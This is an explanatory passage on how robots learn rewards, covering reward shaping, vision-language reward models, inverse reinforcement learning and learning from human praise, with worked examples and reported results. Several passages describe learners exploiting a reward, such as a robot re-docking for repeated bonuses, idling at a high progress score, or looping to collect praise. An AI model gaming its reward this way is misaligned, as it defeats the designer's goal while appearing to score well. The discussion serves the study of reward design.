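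Even a perfect potential can work badly with the wrong starting estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true values as the potential. The shaped reward is then zero for the best action in each square and negative for the others. If all estimates start at zero, an untried bad action looks as good as the best one, so the learner has to try it. If they start slightly below zero, the best action's estimate rises above the others as soon as the learner tries it.

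*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that shaping and starting values have the same effect only under unrealistically strict conditions, because the proof gives the learner with shaping and the learner with adjusted starting values the same sequence of experiences. This condition is less strict than it sounds for learners that keep a separate estimate for every state and action, because learners that rank the actions identically will choose between them with the same probabilities and so tend to have the same experiences. The objection matters more for robots that use neural networks, because correcting one estimate in a network also changes many others. Wiewiora himself recommended replacing shaping with starting values only when the states are discrete, and thought shaping might still help a robot with continuous states.

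Most successful reinforcement learning on robots uses direct shaping, which rewards the robot for being in a good state. Potential-based shaping rewards it for moving to a better state, and guarantees that the added reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two methods on a simulated running humanoid. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly, but the result depended much less on how the designer weighted them. Their main benefit for such a robot may be that they need less tuning.

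### Built-in drives

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, which is a drawback if that policy is poor. Suppose a tidying robot with a nearly empty battery earns one point per toy it puts away, and the discount factor is 0.9. It can put away five more toys, one per step, and then stop for good, which is worth 4.1 points after discounting. Or it can recharge for 30 steps and then put away 100 toys, which is worth only 0.4 points. The first option is worth more under the original reward, so no potential will make the robot recharge.

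If the dock is three steps away, an extra reward of 6 for docking with a low battery raises the value of recharging to 4.8. This is enough to make the robot recharge, and the designer gets 100 tidy toys instead of five. The robot now has a drive to recharge, although nobody wants a charged robot for its own sake. The drive compensates for the robot giving too little weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be unnecessary, since recharging would be worth 47 points without the extra reward. The robot might also exploit the reward by leaving the dock as soon as it can and returning for another 6 points when the battery is low again.

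Animals have drives such as hunger that they did not choose, and researchers have asked whether a search could produce similar drives for artificial learners. David Ackley and Michael Littman tried this in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their simulated creatures lived in a grid world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose movements and changed through learning. The creature became more likely to repeat a movement if the score rose afterward, and less likely if the score fell.

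Ackley and Littman supplied no reward function. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, so evolution selected the evaluation networks. A creature whose network scored predators highly would learn to approach them and usually die early. Populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. In one population that Ackley and Littman followed for much longer, an inherited liking for plants mattered most at first, but an inherited tendency to walk towards plants later became more important. Even this population eventually died out.

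Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned the idea into an optimisation problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated the designer's goal from the reward the agent learns from, and looked for the reward that serves the goal best:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{w} P(w)\; E\left[G(h) \mid r, w\right]$$

The sum runs over possible worlds w, as in Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's standard for designers, but here the designer chooses a reward r and the agent learns the policy. The history h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from r in world w, and G(h) is how well the designer's goal has been met by the end of the agent's life.

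Singh and colleagues tested many reward functions for an agent living in a grid with two boxes. They gave each function to agents in a range of worlds and measured only how well the agents fed themselves. In one version of the experiment, the boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Agents that learned from it spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already had the skill when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from until then.

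In a second experiment, the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different places. The goal depended only on hunger, but the best reward also depended on thirst. A reward only for eating would have given the agent no direct reason to learn where the water was.

In both cases the best reward differed from the goal because the agent had a limited life and a simple learning method. An agent that could work out the best policy for the goal would gain nothing from a different reward. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, and a designer who improves the learning algorithm may need to change the reward. The best reward also depends on P(w). In a home where the boxes always stay empty, an agent with a drive to open them would keep opening them for no benefit. The search for a reward also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate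 needs many simulated lives.

### Rewards from vision-language models

Writing a reward function requires measurements that a household robot often lacks, such as the distance between a ball and a cup. Designers can instead infer a reward from people's behaviour, let people give rewards during practice, or have a pretrained network judge the robot's camera images. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the last approach. In the simplest version, the designer asks an existing vision-language model whether the task looks finished and uses the probability of "true" as the reward. Other designers train such a model further on robot videos. In simulators, where a program can read the position of every object, a language model can write the reward function as code, but the code may reward the wrong behaviour even if it runs exactly as written.

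*ROBOMETER* and *Large Reward Models*, both from March 2026, train a vision-language model further. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-weight model and over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. They labelled each frame of a successful recording with the fraction of the video that had passed, so the fourth of eight frames counted as 50% progress. Failed attempts have no obvious progress labels, since a robot may nearly finish and then drop the object, so the team also trained the model to judge which of two videos showed the task done better. The worse video could be a failed attempt, a recording of a different task, or a successful recording partly played backwards.

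To measure what each part contributed, the team tested versions of the model on videos from three universities that were not in the training data. The first column shows how closely the predicted progress followed time in successful videos, where 1 is perfect. The second shows how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where 1 means every pair is in the right order and 0 is no better than chance.

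| Training | Agreement with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

All three versions followed time almost equally well, but they differed greatly in how well they recognised failure. A test on successful videos alone would not have shown this difference. If there are no ties, the best version's ranking score of 0.64 means that it puts about 82% of pairs in the right order, so it still often misjudges an attempt.

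Liang and colleagues then used ROBOMETER to reward a real robot arm with a pretrained policy. On a one-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. It reached 55% with rewards from RoboReward, an earlier model. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with ROBOMETER and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between the two models on the first task is uncertain. A person still had to put the objects back after each attempt.

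RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. The system counted this as success, ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. ROBOMETER uses only images, so it can't distinguish a firm grip from a loose one until the object slips, and its developers did not train it to recognise dangerous situations.

Wu and colleagues used 24 data sources to train three separate models, each starting from a vision-language model with 8 billion weights. One estimates progress on a scale of eleven levels from 0 to 1, one decides whether the task is complete, and one decides which of two moments is closer to the goal. The progress estimates were off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 for the vision-language model before this training. That error is still large, since always answering 0.5 would have been off by only 0.27 if the test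 frames were spread evenly over the eleven levels. But a constant answer would be useless as a reward, and the trained model put about 80% of pairs of moments from a simulated robot's attempts in the right order.

The team used each reward model to improve a pretrained policy on simulated tasks that the reward models had not been trained on. The policy's success rate rose from 55.6% to 60.7% after practice with the simulator's own reward, which uses information a real robot would not have. The table shows the success rates, in percent, after practice with each kind of learned reward.

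| Kind of reward | Before extra training of the reward model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Task complete or not | 57.6 | 57.0 |
| Comparison of two moments | 53.3 | 56.6 |

Practising with two of the rewards in the first column made the robot worse, and practising with the sum of all three trained rewards made it slightly worse, with a success rate of 55.3%. ROBOMETER raised the success rate to 57.4%, while RoboReward lowered it to 53.4%. The differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per condition, so another training run might change the order. Each team also found that its own model was the best.

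On real robots, Wu and colleagues instead recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. The table gives success rates over 60 trials, in percent.

| Task | Before | Scores from the original model | Scores from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
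| Open a drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

The original model's scores made the robot much better at pulling out a tissue and much worse at opening a drawer. A designer who had tested only the tissue task would not have known that the scores could make the robot worse at another task.

Both teams built in the assumption that progress increases steadily with time. Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is uneven. A robot that searches a drawer for 40 seconds and then picks up the key in two seconds has done little of the task by the halfway point, but that moment is labeled 50% complete. The current image may also not be enough to judge progress. When a robot has to move several identical objects, picking up the first can look almost the same as picking up the second, so a model without memory may give both the same score.

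During simulated practice, Wu and colleagues used the score itself as the robot's reward, which is direct shaping. If success ended the attempt, a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 could earn up to 9 points by staying forever at a progress score of 0.9, but only 1 point by finishing immediately. Using the score as a potential would remove this incentive if a separate, reliable signal marked success. Errors in the score could then slow learning but not change the best policy. If the same model also decides what counts as success, as in ROBOMETER's experiments with practice on a real arm, its errors become part of the goal, and further practice will not correct them.

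## The goals a robot is able to infer

A designer who can't write a good reward function can have the robot infer one from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. It can only find reward functions it can represent, and it must assume something about how people's actions relate to what they want.

### Bayes' rule applied to rewards

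Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each possible reward function as a hypothesis and the demonstrations as data:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R)\prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}$$

R is a candidate reward function and P(R) is its prior. D lists each state s in which the robot saw the teacher act, with the action a she took there. Q_R(s, a) is the return, scored by R, from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over every action b the teacher could have taken. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their total to give the posterior, P(R | D).

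The fraction is the Boltzmann-rational model of the teacher, which assumes that a person chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. The number β ≥ 0 sets how reliable the robot assumes the teacher is. (It is unrelated to the penalty strength β for pretrained policies.) Suppose that under some reward function, putting a cup on the shelf has a return of 5 and leaving it on the floor has a return of 3. With β at 0, the robot expects the teacher to choose each half the time, so it learns nothing from her choice. With β at 1, it expects her to choose the shelf 88% of the time, and with β at 3, 99.8%. A robot with a high β therefore treats a single mistake as strong evidence about what she wants.

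Designers can put knowledge of the task into the prior. According to *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a uniform prior suits a designer who knows only the range of the rewards, while a Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits one who expects them to lie close to particular values. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that calculating the posterior exactly is intractable even in simple settings. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm instead moves from one reward function to another, spending more time at the more probable ones. It compares only two at a time, so it doesn't need the posterior's normalizing constant.

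To choose the robot's actions, Ramachandran and Amir used the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. *Sequential Anomaly Detection* reports the objection that the best policy for this average may not match anything the teacher did. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between two reward functions for carrying a tray past a sofa. One gives 10 points for passing on the left, 6 for going over the top and 0 for passing on the right, and the other swaps left and right. The averages are 5, 6 and 5, so the robot goes over the top, which isn't the best route under either reward function. It is still the safest choice, because it scores 4 points less than the best route whichever reward function is right, while picking a side scores either the same as the best route or 10 points less.

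### Why the prior has to choose

A reward function that gives zero for everything explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. From this set, they preferred those that make the teacher's policy better than the next best by a wide margin. They also penalised large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty favours reward functions that are zero in most states. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a Laplacian prior centred on zero.

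The Boltzmann-rational model rules out the all-zero reward if the teacher's choices are clearly not random, but many others remain. Potential-based shaping shows why, since it lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential:

$$Q_{R'}(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The factor e^(−βΦ(s)) then cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The shaped and unshaped rewards give every demonstration the same probability, so their relative odds stay at their prior value however many demonstrations the robot sees. If β is also unknown, doubling every reward and halving β also leaves these probabilities unchanged.

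Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this ambiguity partial identifiability. They analyse it for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between attempts, and ask when it matters. A robot that confuses a reward with its shaped version will still find the right policy. The ambiguity does harm when two reward functions agree in every situation the teacher demonstrated but disagree elsewhere. If the laptop is always on the left of the table, "keep away from the laptop" and "keep to the right" fit the demonstrations equally well, but they require different behaviour once somebody moves the laptop. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for teachers whose choices are partly random in a similar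 way.

### A push away from the laptop

More varied demonstrations don't help if the robot cannot represent the right goal. In this invented example, a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee on a path that crosses a laptop, and a person pushes the arm so that it goes around the laptop. The push also happens to raise the cup. The robot compares this path with two others the person could have chosen. Figures are in units of 10 centimetres, and the last column shows how far the path enters a safety zone around the laptop.

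| Path | Extra length | Height | Intrusion near laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Round the laptop | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Low over the table | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The robot represents only path length and height. It considers three goals (a short path, a high cup and a low cup), gives them equal priors and sets β to 1. If the person wants a high cup, each path's return is its height, so the probability of the chosen path is e⁴ / (e³ + e⁴ + e¹) = 0.71. That probability is 0.09 if she wants a short path and 0.04 if she wants a low cup. Dividing 0.71 by the sum of the three probabilities gives "high cup" a posterior of 84%. The robot will now lift coffee higher everywhere, including places with no laptop, so the coffee will fall further if it spills.

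The next day the laptop is in a different place, and the push that moves the cup around the laptop also lowers the cup from 3 to 2. The other figures are the same. The table shows the posteriors, in percent, for this robot and for one that also has a "distance to laptop" feature.

| Goal | No laptop feature, one push | No laptop feature, two pushes | Laptop feature, one push | Laptop feature, two pushes |
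|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cup | 84 | 90 | 39 | 15 |
| Short path | 11 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Low cup | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Away from laptop | – | – | 54 | 83 |

With the feature, the robot leans towards the right goal after one push and is fairly sure after two. Without it, the robot becomes more confident that the person wants the cup high, even though the second push lowered it. This happens because the other goals the robot can consider explain the two pushes even less well.

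"High cup" gives the two pushes a combined probability of only 17%, compared with 11% if the person had chosen among the three paths at random. The robot's best explanation is therefore hardly better than chance, but the posterior doesn't show this, just as it didn't for the tidying robot that could not represent ownership.

### Noticing that no goal fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for the robot to keep that information. Designers normally fix β in advance, but in this method the robot estimates it together with the goal. If even the best goal fits only when β is close to zero, the person's behaviour looks random to the robot, which suggests that she cares about something the robot can't represent.

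For demonstrations, they applied the Boltzmann-rational model to whole movements, an approach that goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta \cdot f(x)}}{\sum_{\bar{x}} e^{-\beta\,\theta \cdot f(\bar{x})}}$$

Here x is the demonstrated movement, f(x) lists the values of its features, and θ lists the weight the person puts on each feature. The weighted sum of the features, θ · f(x), is the movement's cost. The sum in the denominator runs over 1,500 sample movements that represent all the possible ones. The overall size of the weights is fixed because otherwise the robot could not tell large weights from a large β. When β is zero, every goal gives the demonstration the same probability, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the goal.

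The team tested this on an arm with seven joints that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot took three features into account: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm by hand in each of four situations.

When the team asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot spread its belief over all the goals at the lowest values of β, as intended.

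The method was less reliable in the other two situations. In one, the team again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position, and some of their movements also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence dropped when it considered all 12 demonstrations together, because the others did not avoid the laptop. In the last situation, the goal was to stay close to the table. The best movement by the robot's formula lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. After one such demonstration, the robot was unsure of the goal even though it could represent it, but all 12 together were enough for the robot to infer it.

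### Learning less from a push the robot can't explain

The full calculation was too slow for a robot that has to react while somebody is pushing it, so the team developed a shortcut for corrections. It compares the push with the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

The actual push has strength ‖u‖, and the weakest push that would have been enough has strength ‖u\*‖. There are k directions in which a person can push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down, nearly all the force brings the cup closer to the table, so the two strengths are similar and the estimate is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup only happens to drop a little, a much weaker push would have lowered it just as far, so the estimate is low.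 For a push of strength 5, the estimate is 24 times higher if the weakest sufficient push has strength 4.9 than if it has strength 1.

The robot converts the estimate into a probability p that the push concerns a feature it knows, and scales its learning accordingly:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\, p\,\left(f(x_D) - f(x_R)\right)$$

The planned path is x_R, the path after the push is x_D, and α is the learning rate. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1 for every push. If p is 0.1, the robot makes only a tenth of the change it would make if p were 1. To calibrate p, the team told 12 more people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. Estimates of β were significantly higher for pushes that concerned a feature the robot knew.

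Another 12 people then compared the new method with one that used a fixed β. In two tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Each person saw the wrong movement and the desired one, then corrected the robot by pushing it.

When the relevant feature was missing, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. There was no significant difference when the robot had the feature, so the caution did not noticeably slow useful learning. In a questionnaire, people reported significantly less unintended learning with the new method. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because the robot had only avoided learning something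 false and still had no feature for the angle of the cup.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that, after noticing a problem, the robot could stop and ask if it is working with a person, or discard the correction and carry on if it is doing a task for her. Discarding the correction seems riskier, since the person may be pushing the arm away from a danger that the robot has no feature for.

The method also works less well as the hypothesis space grows. With hundreds of features, some combination will fit almost any single push, and the robot will mistake a missing feature for slight noise. It then needs many varied corrections before every wrong goal fails to fit them. A low β can also mean that the Boltzmann-rational model is wrong about how this person behaves, and the method can't distinguish that from a missing feature. All the tests involved moving a cup and used only a few features.

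### Features that people teach in words

A robot that detects it is missing a feature needs a way to acquire one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which people supply features by typing corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o, first checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to measure it. It then decides whether to broaden a feature, for instance from "distance to laptop" to distance to any electronic device. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations.

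The researchers tested FLEX in a simulated grid world, in seven scenarios that needed different combinations of these edits. They scored the results from 0 for the worst possible movement to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored between 0.43 and 1.00. Asking the language model for a complete new list in a single step produced scores between 0.64 and 0.99.

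In a study, 12 people each gave a simulated arm a series of five corrections with each of three systems. The tasks included carrying coffee past electronics and a lit candle past paper. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only and remove-only systems at understanding what they meant. But the researchers had told them which preferences to teach, and most people share all of those preferences. FLEX also ignores information about how much a feature matters, so it would learn nothing about the required distance from "stay even further away".

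### Masked IRL

Each new feature also adds reward functions that fit the same demonstrations. At the extreme, a neural network that works directly from the robot's full state can represent almost any goal, and it easily picks up coincidences in a small set of demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make some of these reward functions less likely without removing them.

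Their robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the state, including the position and rotation of the gripper and the locations of the objects. The language model, again GPT-4o, reads the instruction that comes with a demonstration and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward network if its output changes:

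$$L = L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda\, E\left[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1 - m_j)\left|r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\right|\right]$$

The first term measures how badly the reward function r explains the demonstrations. In the second, ℓ is the instruction, m_j is the mark for number j, and s^(j) is the state s after a random change to that number. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a preference bias, because the network can still use a number marked irrelevant if that improves the fit enough. The team compared it with a restriction bias, which replaced the irrelevant numbers with zeros.

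In simulation, the team varied five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. A person could want more of a feature, want less of it or not care about it, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences once the case of not caring about any feature is excluded. The team measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two movements. To match Masked IRL, a network that received the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average. Replacing the numbers marked irrelevant with zeros worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when they came from the language model, because a single wrong mark hid something the network needed.

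The language model made many such mistakes. Even with clear instructions, 21% of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With vague ones, such as "stay away", this rose to 47%. The team therefore had a second model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrite the instruction, for instance as "Stay away from the table". Its rewrites included the right meaning 76% of the time. With the rewritten instructions, the share of marked numbers that were irrelevant fell to about 30%, but the first model missed 12% of the relevant numbers instead of 9%.

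On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, Masked IRL chose movements whose shortfall from the best available ones was 45% smaller than that of the network without marks. With perfect marks, the shortfall was 59% smaller, so the language model's marks achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement on this task. However, the robot could only choose among the 19 numbers its designers had supplied, so if the person had been worried about a phone, the robot could not have used the marks to find the phone's position.

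### Misleading features and stated reasons

People can also say directly why they prefer something. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn from comparisons, in which a teacher sees two attempts and picks the better one. Suppose she always prefers the attempt in which the robot handles the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is always red. The rule "choose the red cube" then fits every comparison too.

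ReCouPLe adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in a high-dimensional space, and another network represents each attempt as a point in that space. The system splits the predicted reward into a part that lies along the reason's direction and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to explain the teacher's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also penalises any difference between the remainders for the two attempts, which makes it harder for the system to attribute the choice to something else, such as the cube's colour.

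The team trained reward models on four simulated tasks, two in which the larger cube was red and two in which it was blue, and then swapped the colours. The table shows the percentage of the time that each model, working from camera images, preferred the right attempt after the swap.

| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 17 | 61 | 46 | 5 |
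| All tasks together, no reasons | 53 | 87 | 83 | 59 |
| All tasks together, reasons as an extra score | 81 | 97 | 95 | 83 |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

A score of 5% on pulling is far worse than guessing, and shows that the model had learned the colour almost perfectly. Training on all the tasks together helped a lot even without reasons, because no single colour was right in all of them. Adding the reasons removed most of the remaining errors.

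The benefit was much smaller when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. ReCouPLe raised average accuracy over the four tasks only from 86% to 88%, and it did worse on pulling. Teachers may not need to explain every choice. In a version with two tasks and numerical descriptions, accuracy on picking up the larger cube was 60% without reasons, 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons and 82% with reasons for all of them.

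A program generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct. A person may give a reason that sounds sensible but had little to do with her choice, and ReCouPLe would then steer the reward towards the wrong feature.

### What the language model assumes

These systems rely on a language model's assumptions to different degrees. In ReCouPLe, the person names the feature that matters, and the language model only has to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. In Masked IRL, the language model identifies which parts of the state an instruction refers to. In FLEX, it also infers why the person complained and which other objects the complaint covers. If someone wants coffee kept away from only one old laptop, the robot may therefore start avoiding every phone and calculator as well.

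Some of the knowledge comes from the designers. The prompts for Masked IRL tell the language model to consider horizontal distance for bulky objects such as a person, and they include an example that defines distance from the table as height. The results therefore don't show how well the language model would do with objects that such hints don't cover.

The language model itself mostly adds knowledge of what people usually want. The FLEX paper acknowledges that this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Suppose a person says "stay away" and guides the robot's arm around a laptop with a houseplant beside it. She wants to protect the plant, but the language model gives "laptop" a probability of 95% because people often worry about spilling coffee on laptops. Both goals explain the demonstration equally well, so the probability will stay at 95% however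 often she repeats it.

If somebody moves the plant to the other side of the table, new demonstrations can correct the mistake. If each demonstration is ten times as likely under the right goal, two of them will turn odds of 19 to 1 for the laptop into odds of about 5 to 1 for the plant. But new demonstrations can't correct the mistake if the system has already deleted the plant from the robot's state. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest using feedback from people to improve the marks. Since their system already writes out its interpretation of a vague instruction, a robot could show the person the sentence "Stay away from the laptop" and let her correct it before training begins.

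## Assumptions about how people teach

A robot with every feature it needs can still misunderstand its teacher, because it also has to assume how her behaviour relates to her goals. Suppose a tidying robot has carried a toy halfway to the toy box when its teacher says "good". She may be rewarding the last step, or telling the robot that taking the toy to the box is the right thing to do, or that it is doing better than before. What the robot learns depends on which of these meanings its designers assumed.

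### Three ways to learn from the same word

A designer who treats praise as a reward can put it into the Q-learning rule, with the teacher's feedback h in place of the programmed reward:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Suppose "good" counts as 1, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot's estimate for carrying on is 3, and its best estimate one step nearer the box is 4. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 1.6, so the estimate for carrying on rises by 0.5 × 1.6, to 3.8.

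TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe and extend, trains the robot to predict the teacher's feedback. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(h - H(s,a)\right)$$

where H(s, a) is the feedback the robot expects for action a in state s. The robot takes the action with the highest H and ignores any feedback that might come later, as if γ were zero. The teacher therefore has to take the later consequences into account herself, and her feedback serves as an estimate of each action's long-run value.

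In COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed, the robot treats feedback as a judgement relative to its current behaviour. The method assumes that the teacher reports an action's advantage over what the robot usually does:

$$h \approx Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

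V is the return the robot can expect if it keeps behaving as it does now, and θ represents its policy parameters. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and criticism moves them the other way. If the robot has two actions to choose from, one of which is to carry on, and it carries on 60% of the time, one "good" can raise this to 69%.

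The table shows what each method does with "good" and with silence, starting from the same numbers. It counts silence as zero feedback.

| Method | Quantity for "carry on" | Before | After "good" | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise as reward | Estimated return | 3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| TAMER | Expected feedback | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| COACH | Probability | 60% | 69% | 60% |

With TAMER, "good" makes carrying on look worse, because the robot had expected stronger praise.

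All three methods also need an assumption about the trainer's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues used a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they credited feedback to the action six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds. When they ran TAMER on the same robot, it divided the credit among the roughly 18 actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which had a different task and different trainers, the delay that worked was just over a second.

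### When praise makes a loop worth repeating

Treating praise as a reward can send a robot in circles, like the simulated bicycle, if the teacher praises progress but doesn't punish the robot for undoing it. Suppose she says "good" for every step towards the toy box and nothing when the robot steps back. One step from the box, the robot can finish and collect a last "good", or it can step back and forth forever. With γ at 0.99, stepping back and forth is worth

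$$0.99 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^5 + \dots = \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50$$

The last "good" would have to be worth 50 ordinary ones to make the robot finish. In this example, the robot prefers the loop whenever γ is above about 0.62. Potential-based shaping prevents such loops by subtracting exactly as much for a step back as it gave for the step forward. A designer can write rewards this way, but people don't naturally give them this way.

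Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They tested how common it is using recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to drive up a steep hill. A learner that treated this feedback as a reward ended with the worst possible performance for all 19 trainers when γ was 1, and for 18 of them when γ was 0.99. These people had trained a TAMER learner, so they might have given different feedback to a learner that looked further ahead.

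In a second experiment, people therefore trained learners that used the discount factor, γ, under test. They tried to teach a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, and success fell as γ rose. Of the 42 trainers, 35 gave feedback that would have made at least one loop worth repeating forever with γ at 1.

A low γ avoids the loops, but the robot then learns only which steps its teacher approves of. Knox and Stone also fixed the loops by letting the robot treat arrival at the goal as the start of a new trip, so that finishing no longer ended the praise. With γ at 0.99, 19 of these learners came to reach the goal reliably, and 18 of the 19 could also reach it from all ten squares off the best path. When the researchers blocked the path, nine of the 19 found a way round, but none of the learners with γ below 0.9 did.

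The remedy depended on a learner that could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. A second version mostly updated squares near the robot, as many learning methods do, and performed much worse. Praise made the familiar squares look valuable, so the robot tended to stay among them. A robot in a real home has far too many possible states to recalculate all their values.

### How untrained people use rewards

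In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had eighteen people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning and treated their feedback as a reward. Participants could drag the mouse at any time to send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1, and could attach it to a particular object. The researchers told participants that these messages were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

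On average, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive. Most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was performing badly, so her improvement doesn't explain the tendency. Some said in interviews that they thought positive feedback would work better. Knox and Stone found the same tendency in 46 people who had trained TAMER learners to play Tetris or drive the car up the hill. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback, and one gave equal amounts.

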